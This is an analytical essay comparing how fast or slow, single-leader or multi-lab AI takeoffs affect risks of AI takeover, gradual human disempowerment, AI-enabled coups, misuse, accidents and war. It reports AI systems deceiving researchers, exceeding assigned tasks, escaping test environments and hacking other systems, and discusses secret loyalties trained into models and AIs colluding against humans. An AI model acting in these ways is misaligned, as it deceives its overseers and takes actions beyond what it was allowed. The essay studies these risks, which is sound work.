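The argument works only if there are many AIs whose values formed independently. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, at least one out of 100 almost certainly will, but with four AIs the chance is only 34 percent. If all 100 come from the same training process, there may be a 10 percent chance that all of them share human values and a 90 percent chance that none do, which is no better than having one AI.

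A friendly tenth of the AIs would also have to be strong enough to affect the outcome. Small states survive partly because larger ones find them useful or gain little by conquering them. AIs that could run the economy without people might have no such reason to make concessions to them. They might also bargain with each other more easily than people could play them off against each other.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warned against treating a single dominant AI as the central danger. Many misaligned systems could compete, make deals and still leave humanity with no power. For Carlsmith, the important question is whether people have been left out, which the number of AIs sharing power doesn't settle. Whether AIs succeed in taking power depends on how capable they are and how much opposition they meet.

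The two positions are compatible because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss what is likely, while Carlsmith discusses what is possible. Having several AIs may give people more chances to find an ally among them, but the AIs could still disempower people by acting together. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how similar the AIs' goals are and how well they can cooperate without human help.

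Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that several AIs could fight for a long time without any winning, and that people could die even if many of the AIs were on their side. They accept that relying on a single AI could be safer if such conflict were likely enough.

### Near parity and safety work

The calculations so far use a fixed 10 percent chance of failure for each lab. But labs that are nearly level may cut testing short to avoid falling behind. CFG warns that market incentives and geopolitical rivalry encourage superficial shortcuts in controlling AI. A lab that is a month ahead loses first place if it spends two months looking for a fault, while a lab with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still be ahead.

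This pressure could cancel the protection from having several labs. Suppose a catastrophe requires at least two of four labs to fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe is 5.2 percent, about half the 10 percent risk from a single careful lab. If racing raises each lab's chance of failure to about 14 percent, the risk returns to roughly 10 percent. If a catastrophe required all four to fail, each lab's chance of failure would have to reach 56 percent to bring the risk back to 10 percent.

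Competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

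This is a counterexample to the claim that labs in a close race will release whatever they have. But Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A lab that held back would lose much more in a takeoff where each new model greatly sped up work on the next. A lab can also use an unreleased model for the internal research that drives a takeoff.

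The tests also worked because the model misbehaved where researchers could see it. A model that hid its faults might have passed them, and extra caution about known problems wouldn't have helped.

A dominant lab has more freedom to be careful, but it might not use that freedom. Its leaders might be overconfident or want profits sooner, and no outsider would have an equally capable AI to check their claims. So in a slow takeoff with one dominant lab, safety depends heavily on that lab's judgement. In a close race, even a lab with excellent judgement may feel unable to act on it for fear of falling behind.

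### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In Christiano's *What failure looks like, part 1*, the measurable targets that AIs pursue slowly come to shape the future more than human goals do. The loss doesn't become irreversible at any one moment, and people may survive with very little say in what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control through ordinary incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI. Companies and states have needed people as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers, which has given people some influence over them. As AI replaces people in these roles, that influence may shrink.

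Competition could cause humans to lose control to AI even if no human manager hands it over. Suppose firms with human managers grow 5 percent a year and firms that AI runs entirely grow 50 percent. If the AI-run firms start with 1 percent of the economy, they outgrow the others and have about half of it after 13 years.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional danger that arises from many agents rather than one. It describes a pathway in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Fixing any single AI wouldn't prevent this. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from how society uses AI and provides for people without jobs.

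Competition makes human disempowerment hard to stop, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge falls behind. In a slow takeoff with one dominant actor, that actor could keep people in charge without falling behind. But everyone else might still lose their bargaining power, because the dominant actor would no longer need their work.

The process can also be fast. Flash Economy describes much of it happening within two years, during which states that try to hold back quickly fall behind economically. In a fast takeoff with several leading labs, people could lose influence through competition before they noticed the trend, let alone agreed on a response.

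*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the work by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Resistance from workers and voters could interrupt that progress. It would have a better chance of succeeding in a slow takeoff, because people would have more time to protest while the economy still depended on them.

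### Which scenarios do experts worry about?

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. The 75 who replied divided 100 percent among five scenarios and "other". Their average answers were:

| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| One AI suddenly becomes superintelligent and takes over | 16% |
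| What failure looks like, part 1 | 18% |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | 16% |
| War and misuse, two scenarios combined | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of them gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since starting work on AI safety, 69 percent had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a sudden single superintelligence.

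The researchers gave the two slow scenarios with many AIs, taken together, about twice the probability of the sudden scenario with a single AI. They could have done so even if they thought a sudden takeoff was more dangerous. Suppose a slow takeoff with many AIs has an 80 percent chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe a quarter of the time, while a sudden takeoff with one AI has a 20 percent chance and would lead to catastrophe half the time. The slow case then accounts for two-thirds of the total risk of catastrophe, although the sudden one is twice as dangerous if it happens.

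The survey also didn't list a fast takeoff with many AIs or a slow one with a single winner as separate scenarios. Respondents worried about either could only put it under "other" or interpret a listed scenario broadly enough to include it.

Newer surveys don't fill that gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, asked forecasters to consider different rates of AI progress to partly identify the extra danger from rapid progress. That helps show how speed affects the risk, but not how the number of actors sharing the lead affects it.

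*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median estimate was a 25 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100, but the survey doesn't break this down by scenario. They leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while 73 percent wanted more effort against people using AI to take over. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had recommended memos that promoted this concern.

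## Which case makes it easier for a few people to seize or keep power?

Even if alignment works, a president, a general or a chief executive could use obedient AI to take over a country and keep it.

A slow takeoff with one dominant actor seems to make it easier for a few people to seize or keep power. The leader has years to build up power legally, and nobody else has AI good enough to check it. In a fast takeoff shared by several labs, anyone who tries to seize power faces capable opponents, though courts and legislatures have little time to react. Some routes to power work about equally well in both cases.

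### Why rulers need other people

Tom Davidson discusses *AI-Enabled Coups*, his 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He distinguishes military coups, in which officers take power abruptly and illegally, from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists.

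Both kinds depend on other people going along. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won. They capture radio stations, announce their victory and count on nobody contradicting them. A small part of an army can beat a majority that opposes it if the soldiers in that majority don't know the others oppose it too.

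The plotters then have to run the country. After one military coup in Ghana, discontent was so widespread that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even established dictators need supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon them.

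### What obedient AI would change

A leader could remove this dependence most directly by replacing officials and soldiers with AI loyal to that leader alone. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so they would be unlikely to obey a president who ordered a coup. Davidson warns that current law might allow military robots that simply follow the commander in chief's instructions. To get such a workforce, a leader needs control of one organisation and AI that can do its work. The leader doesn't need more advanced AI than anyone else has, because four equally advanced labs could all sell to the same president.

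A less visible method is to give an AI a *secret loyalty*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines this as intentionally causing a model to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, so it wasn't a secret loyalty by that definition, but it showed what one might look like. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train freely available models to have simple secret loyalties that some audits miss.

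Planting a secret loyalty in an AI requires access to one lab's training process, but that lab doesn't need a lead over other labs. A lead does make the loyalty harder to find, as Hadshar argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, because outsiders then have only weaker AI to search for it. An AI that helps build its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them, and one of them could eventually run part of an army.

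The third mechanism in the report is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which could help plotters with strategy, persuasion and hacking. This mechanism does require a lead, but over the people who would resist, such as judges, legislators and journalists. Most of them can use only the AI that labs release.

Faster progress can put every lab far ahead of the public even if the labs stay level with each other. Suppose every lab releases its models three months after it starts using them. Each lab's insiders then have AI about 1.4 times as capable as the public's if capability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. A government could create a similar gap by classifying the best models and letting only the executive branch use them.

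### How one leader could entrench itself legally

A company that dominates a slow takeoff may not need a coup to take power. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagined a corporation taking over its government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. He usually assumed that AIs had already taken over the corporation, but human owners with obedient AI could use the same methods.

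Capturing a government is a much faster way to gain power than outgrowing the rest of the world economy. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, according to Hadshar, so one that captured the American government would gain influence over an economy at least about 25 times its size. The company could use AI to run a separate campaign to win over each member of Congress, offering money and expert help with re-election.

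The company could also use its lead to acquire things that rivals can't copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance:

- buying land or signing exclusive deals for rare minerals and good power-generation sites before others recognise their value
- filing patents on an unprecedented scale
- shaping national and international regulation to suit the leader
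- building solar farms and other infrastructure on the high seas or in space, where ownership is unclear.

Even if a follower copies the leader's AI within a year, the leader might still own the best sites and the patents. Owning them is therefore especially useful to a leader that expects its technical advantage to fade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia as a historical example. It grew from a modest regional state in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly because of better military technology. Its territory grew by an average of only about 1.1 percent a year, and the modern Russian state still owes much of its power to the land it inherited. A country might do something similar in space. In a podcast episode, Forethought (2026) discusses whether the United States, which could have around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is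 flying, could lock its rivals out of space. One of the guests, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build that capability but not use it.

But a company keeps most of these advantages only as long as a government enforces them. A legislature can cancel a patent, tax a windfall or break up a monopoly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more broadly that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

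Hadshar offers one explanation in a made-up scenario. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its competitors do the same within months. The American government fears China, so it puts all AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes.

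When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035, the companies' executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to because their AI systems shape what everyone else on the council knows.

Correction fails in this scenario because the government relies on the companies for both money and information. Each public step looks lawful, but the advisers favour Apex in ways that less advanced AI can't detect. Apex didn't start with a long lead. The government turned a close race into a concentrated industry by merging the competitors.

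### What rival labs can and can't prevent

When several labs lead a fast takeoff, they can check each other's AI for secret loyalties as well as misalignment. Legislators can ask one company's model to check another's advice. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get the tools for testing each system from someone other than its supplier.

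An army that buys AI from several vendors may still be vulnerable to a coup. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10 percent of the AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. If an army divided its AI equally among four labs, a plotter inside one of them would control 25 percent, and the other 75 percent would protect the country only if they actively resisted. But AI that decides for itself when to fight in a constitutional crisis would also be dangerous, because it could misjudge which side was acting lawfully.

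Governments have long divided their armed forces to make coups harder, which scholars call counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing AI in a similar way helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Imagine a country with three ways to stop a coup: an army that uses lab A's AI, a police force that uses lab B's, and a court that can order lab C to shut down the plotters' systems. If the army and the police run their AI in the same data centre, plotters need to compromise only that data centre and lab C. If lab C's systems are in that data centre too, plotters need to compromise only the data centre.

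Competition between labs also restrains a head of state less than it restrains a lab. A single dominant company may be able to stop a president from getting an army loyal to him by refusing to build it, but if four companies are level, a president refused by one can ask the other three. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War a warning shot for the risks of concentrated power over AI.

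Rival labs might not want to help stop a power grab. A lab that discovers a plot could demand a share of the power in exchange for staying silent. Hadshar warns that leaders who think everyone else is trying to consolidate power may try to seize it first. Few people have worked through such cases in detail. After the AI Futures Project published a scenario about a takeover by a chief executive, a reader asked what would happen if there were two or three equally capable companies and only one or two had power-hungry leaders.

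Institutions outside the labs may be too slow to stop a power grab. If technology moves ten times as fast as today, a nine-month court case would span as much change as seven and a half years do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert F. Kennedy, who believed that if American leaders had had to decide within 24 hours during the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis, they would have chosen a much riskier course. Lab employees can act faster than courts by refusing orders or warning the public, but labs that automate their research will have fewer employees who know what is going on.

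Having several closely matched labs in one country also does little to protect people in another from a power grab. A government could buy AI from abroad, or download it, and use it to replace its police. It only needs better AI than its own citizens have, not the best in the world. Several countries could therefore have similarly capable AI and each be ruled by a dictator.

### Does gradual change give institutions time?

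Slow concentration of power gives voters, courts and journalists more chances to reverse it. If a country votes every four years, a six-month takeoff has a one-in-eight chance of including an election, while an eight-year takeoff includes two.

In 2025, Davidson called Hungary perhaps the best recent example of a country becoming more autocratic by gradually removing checks and balances. But on 12 April 2026, voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16-year rule. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that the opposition party Tisza won 53 percent of the vote and Orbán's coalition 38 percent. An electoral system that rewards the winner gave Tisza 138 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. Turnout reached a record 79.5 percent, and Orbán conceded defeat, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026).

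The opposing view is that slow concentration is more dangerous because no single step provokes enough resistance, whereas a sudden coup gives its opponents an obvious moment to act together. Qureshi summarises Hadshar's view that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup or dramatic end to democracy, with elections still taking place but no longer mattering.

Davidson describes Venezuela as a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the mid-twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Opponents briefly jailed the president along the way, but he returned, won re-election and became an autocrat. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's finding that democracies now erode more often through leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. Her finding is about how often each happens, so it doesn't prove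 that a gradual attempt is more likely to succeed. Hadshar notes that democracies still rarely slide all the way into dictatorship.

Extra years help much less if the means of correction weaken over time. If each election had a 25 percent chance of removing a leader, the chance of removal within four elections would be 68 percent. If the leader's growing power halved the chance after every election, the total would be only 40 percent after four elections and would never exceed about 42 percent, however many more were held.

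Hungary isn't entirely reassuring for a slow takeoff, either. Orbán held power for sixteen years, longer than many slow takeoffs would last. Péter Magyar, who defeated him, was a former ruling-party insider who had broken with him two years earlier, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). A leader who relied on obedient AI instead of ambitious colleagues would have fewer insiders to fear. So the historical record probably makes gradual concentration look easier to reverse than it would be once AI could do the work of officials and soldiers.

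### Could the rule become permanent?

Past regimes have ended because supporters defected, workers went on strike, people rebelled, rulers died or foreign powers intervened. AI could weaken most of these threats within a single country. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would have little effect if AI did all the economic and military work. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that scriptures and constitutions have helped religions and states last for centuries, and add that AI could store and copy a regime's values exactly. A ruler's death might then change very little.

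No outside power can remove the government of a country that is far ahead of the others, especially if economic feedback keeps widening its lead. Countries at a similar level can put pressure on each other's rulers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make binding treaties possible, with automated armies that verifiably can't break them. Rival dictators could use such treaties to guarantee each other's rule, so a balance of power between states wouldn't necessarily protect the people who live in them.

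The mechanisms depend on concentration and speed to different degrees:

| Mechanism | Does it need one actor far ahead? | Does a fast takeoff help it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | No, only control of one organisation | Not directly |
| Secret loyalty | No, but a lead makes it harder to detect | Yes, by leaving less time for checks |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Only over those who would resist | Yes, because unreleased AI is further ahead |
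| Legal entrenchment or capture of a government | Usually | No, because deals, laws and lobbying take time |
| Permanent rule in one country | No | Not directly |
| Permanent rule over the world | Yes, at the level of states, unless rulers agree to share it | Not directly |

The risks of legal entrenchment and permanent rule over the world depend mainly on how concentrated AI progress is, which is why a slow takeoff with one leader looks worse overall. The risk of exclusive access also depends on speed, because a fast takeoff can put every lab far ahead of the public. The risk from loyal AI workforces depends instead on whose orders an army's or a government's AI obeys, which a country has to settle regardless of how many labs it has or how quickly they advance.

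## Which case makes misuse, accidents and war more likely?

Even if AI does what its owners want and they don't use it to seize power, criminals can misuse it, it can fail by accident, and states can go to war over it. A fast takeoff shared by several labs probably leads to more misuse and more frequent accidents. A slow takeoff with one leader should have fewer accidents, but a single accident could affect almost everyone. Each case makes war more likely in a different way, so it is much harder to judge which has the higher risk of war.

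In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate misuse as a low risk if the US government runs one national AI project and a high risk if private labs keep competing under light regulation. They rate the risk of war as high with the national project and medium with the competing labs. These ratings are judgements. The national project they consider is also racing against other countries, so it combines one dominant developer at home with rivalry abroad.

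### Why the weakest safeguards matter most

Someone who wants AI to help with a crime needs only one model that will do it. Suppose five labs sell equally capable models. Four of them refuse 99.9 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and the fifth refuses 80 percent. The average refusal rate is about 96 percent, but criminals will go to the fifth lab, where one request in five succeeds. Their success rate would stay the same if the four careful labs improved their safeguards, but it would fall to one in a thousand if the fifth lab matched the others.

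A dominant lab takes away this choice only if no other model is capable enough for the attack. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that a model only has to be "good enough" to design a pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack. He expects such models to become available much faster than effective global safeguards.

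Brundage also expects a period in which only the very best models help attackers much, and he wants standards that prolong it. For example, getting dangerous help from a model should be harder than acquiring the same ability another way. One dominant lab could adopt that standard by itself, but several competing labs would all have to adopt it, including whichever one stood to gain most from ignoring it.

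Fast progress makes misuse harder to defend against. Suppose each new dangerous capability becomes widely available four months after a lab first develops it, and society has a defence ready after twelve months. Attackers then have eight months to use the capability before the defence is ready. If a new capability arrives every two years, society is exposed about a third of the time. If one arrives every two months, society faces about four at once that it can't yet defend against. AI could speed up some defences, such as repairing software, but people still have to test vaccines and factories still have to produce them.

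In a slow takeoff, the leader can lose exclusive control over dangerous capabilities long before it loses its lead. Suppose that in the second year of a ten-year takeoff, the leader builds a model that could help design a pathogen, and its nearest rival is two years behind. By the fourth year, the rival also has a model that could help criminals do this, even though the leader's newest model may be far better. The two-year delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

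Barnett and Scher doubt that preparation would be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the Perry World House volume, worries more about individuals than about states. States can deter each other from using such weapons, and they have to avoid infecting their own people. But he thinks that if anyone could make a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

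AI agents can already hack real systems. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR each published a report on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites these reports as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. On that reading, the incident was an accident rather than misuse, but a criminal with equally capable agents and no safeguards could choose the targets.

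### Many small accidents or one large one

According to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by December 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These disclosures show that serious accidents can happen at more than one leading lab, though they don't prove that competition caused them. Each additional lab is another place where an accident can start, and labs in a close race have less time to test, which makes an accident at each of them more likely.

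A single provider could test more carefully, but its faults would reach everyone. Suppose four hurried labs each serve a quarter of all users and each has a 4 percent chance a year of a fault that disables its service. Suppose instead that one careful provider serves everyone and has a 1 percent chance a year of such a fault.

| | Four hurried labs | One careful provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one serious fault in a year | 15% | 1% |
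| Average share of users affected in a year | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that everyone is affected in the same year | 1 in 390,000 | 1 in 100 |

The careful provider does better on the first two measures and far worse on the third. Which measure matters most depends on whether users have a fallback. A hospital can cope with a failed AI system if it can switch to another company's or still has staff who can do the work. After years of relying on one provider, it may have neither option. The figure of 1 in 390,000 assumes that the labs share no weak point, such as a data centre.

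*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post in favour of decentralised AI, lists single points of failure among the dangers of having one dominant organisation, and adds that they attract attackers and extortionists. It also argues that a single organisation usually puts less effort into finding faults than many organisations and users combined. Extensive testing inside labs has often missed problems that the public found after release. In a fast takeoff, though, labs may use their best models internally for months before anyone outside can test them.

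Frequent accidents can also do more harm combined than they would separately. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk in which a series of disruptions each leave society less able to handle the next, until important systems collapse together. A fast takeoff makes this more likely because the next disruption may arrive before people have recovered from the last.

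The most dangerous accident might be a war that nobody chose. Brundage calls this a *flash war*, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One country's automated defences misread a movement by the other side and respond, the other side's systems respond to that, and the fighting escalates before any leader understands what is happening. A flash war requires at least two heavily automated militaries, and it becomes more likely if they adopt new systems faster than diplomats can agree on how to handle a false alarm. Such agreements can come late, as when the superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

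### The triple risk of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would expose both countries to three dangers: losing the race, war, and losing control of AI altogether. The race could lead to war because it would encourage both sides to automate military decisions, make their relative strength harder to judge, and raise fears of falling behind. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but loss of control is new and could be the worst.

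Loss of control is hard to prevent in a race partly because the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. If nine out of ten developers think a system is too dangerous to build, the tenth can still build it. If all ten mean well, the one that builds it is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

In a fast takeoff near parity, misuse, accidents and war are all dangers at once, since a country that leads in March could be behind by May. In a slow takeoff with one dominant country, the leader has much less reason to fear being overtaken, but the follower is already behind and must choose between accepting its position and fighting. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a dominant lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the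 American government would give safety priority.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether countries have to race at all. They give the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Their own estimates change the payoffs:

| | Usual argument | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
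| One country races alone | 4 for it, 0 for the other | 3 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both countries race | 2 each | 1 each |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. In the revised version, racing while the other country holds back is no better than mutual restraint, because a lead may not bring dominance. A country then has reason to race only if it expects the other to race, and talk of an inevitable race could create that expectation. Rendall and colleagues see this happening in the United States, while China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. But the payoff of 3 for racing alone depends on leads being hard to keep. If one country could gain the lasting lead described in Sytsma's model, the payoff might return to 4.

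### When rivals disagree about who is stronger

War destroys lives and wealth, so two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

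Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a war over some prize, and fighting would cost each of them a tenth of its value. Each expects to get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the prize from war, so any settlement that gives both at least 0.4 is better than fighting. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.2, and no settlement can satisfy both. In general, no deal is possible when

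p₁ + p₂ − 1 > c₁ + c₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two countries' own estimates of their chances and c₁ and c₂ are their costs of war.

Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them so, and explaining its war plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

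AI creates more room for disagreements like this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, points out that satellites can reveal how many data centres a country has but not which algorithms it runs or how capable its AI is. Fast progress also makes intelligence about a rival go out of date sooner. A two-month-old estimate of a rival's capability is too low by a factor of about 1.3 if that capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of four if it doubles every month. The error matters most when the two sides are nearly equal, because it can change which side is expected to win, and much less when one side is a hundred times as capable.

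When two countries are nearly equal in power, the temptation to strike first can prevent a settlement even if both sides agree on the facts. If whichever country attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning, each could expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so each would again need at least 0.6 from a settlement to stay at peace. A cyberattack that disabled an opponent's forces before they could respond might create an advantage like this. Fearon thinks few real wars start for this reason alone, because an advantage that large would have made peace impossible from the moment both sides had the weapons. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept and makes other disputes harder to resolve.

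There are two reasons to be cautious about linking this route to a fast multipolar takeoff. First, Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as a sign that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. If hidden capabilities often caused wars, the records should show leaders reasoning this way. Second, Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that faster AI development could make relations between states more stable, because a long period of ambiguity is dangerous.

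### When one side expects to decline

Countries can also fight when they agree perfectly about who is stronger. Suppose a rival holds half of what two countries are competing over, such as trade, territory and influence. It expects its share to fall to a fifth as the leader's AI improves. Fighting now would cost it a tenth of the total. On average it would get

0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

from war, compared with 0.2 if it waited, so it would rather fight. This calculation makes several assumptions:

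- A country's share matches its chance of winning a war.
- The winner takes everything and keeps it, so a war now ends the decline.
- Both sides agree on the odds, and neither minds taking risks.
- The leader can't bind itself to be generous later.

If the leader would also lose a tenth by fighting, both countries would do better to keep the even split permanently. The leader might sincerely promise this today. But once it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it can expect 0.7 from fighting, so the most it can credibly promise the rival is 0.3, which is still below 0.4. Fearon stresses that the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders took such large risks in 1914 partly because they feared how Russia would use its growing power in the Balkans, where no one could have enforced a Russian promise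 of restraint.

A slow takeoff with one leader fits this pattern, because a rival can watch the gap grow and has time to prepare an attack. But a slow decline also gives the rival less reason to attack now. Suppose the countries divide the stakes again each year, and war reduces the rival's share by a tenth of the total every year. The table adds up the rival's yearly shares over the number of years the rival looks ahead.

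| Years considered | Fight now | Wait, and share falls to 0.2 after one year | Wait, and share falls steadily over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

A government that looks five years ahead would fight to prevent a sudden fall but accept a gradual one. If it looked more than about eight years ahead, it would fight to prevent the gradual fall too, so a government that looks 20 years ahead would fight in both cases.

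Formal models also suggest that both fast and slow shifts in power can lead to war. Powell (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the countries save by avoiding war. If avoiding war saves them 0.2 in total, a sudden shift of 0.3 exceeds that threshold, while a shift of 0.03 a year is well below it. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay.

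So a rival has a stronger motive to attack in a fast takeoff, but a better opportunity in a slow one. A slow takeoff is more dangerous only if the rival looks far ahead, expects its decline to continue, and thinks an attack would stop it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold now. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing the other's data centres over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. A race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

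### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

In the example, the losses from fighting equal a tenth of the stakes, but a nuclear war could destroy nearly everything. If the rival's losses from fighting would exceed 0.3, it does better to accept the fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Nuclear weapons should therefore make preventive war between two nuclear powers much less likely, and they also limit what a dominant country can demand. AI could remove those limits if it let one side attack without retaliation.

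LawAI describes Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment listed three ways to defeat nuclear retaliation. A country could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles.

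Fearon argues in his Perry World House chapter that none of these is likely to work reliably, even with superintelligence. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and buried weapons all at once, and it could never rehearse against the real target. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy them all only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent each, at least one would still survive about a tenth of the time. Lalwani's colleague Sam Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

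The defender can also respond, often cheaply, by hiding roads under netting, building decoy launchers or playing recordings of submarines into the sea. Fearon thinks a nuclear state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities if missile defence became nearly perfect. None of this would require AI as good as the rival's. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its weapons make an invasion very unlikely. If nuclear weapons continue to deter invasion in this way, even a country with an enormous economic lead couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

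The speed of takeoff affects this argument more than the number of leaders does. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a first strike may at times look possible. Rivals would see a country covering the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, but they might get no warning if it used AI to get more out of the satellite images it already had. Slow industrial growth should therefore be less dangerous than a sudden improvement in software, though Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect technical and political obstacles to remain even in a fast takeoff.

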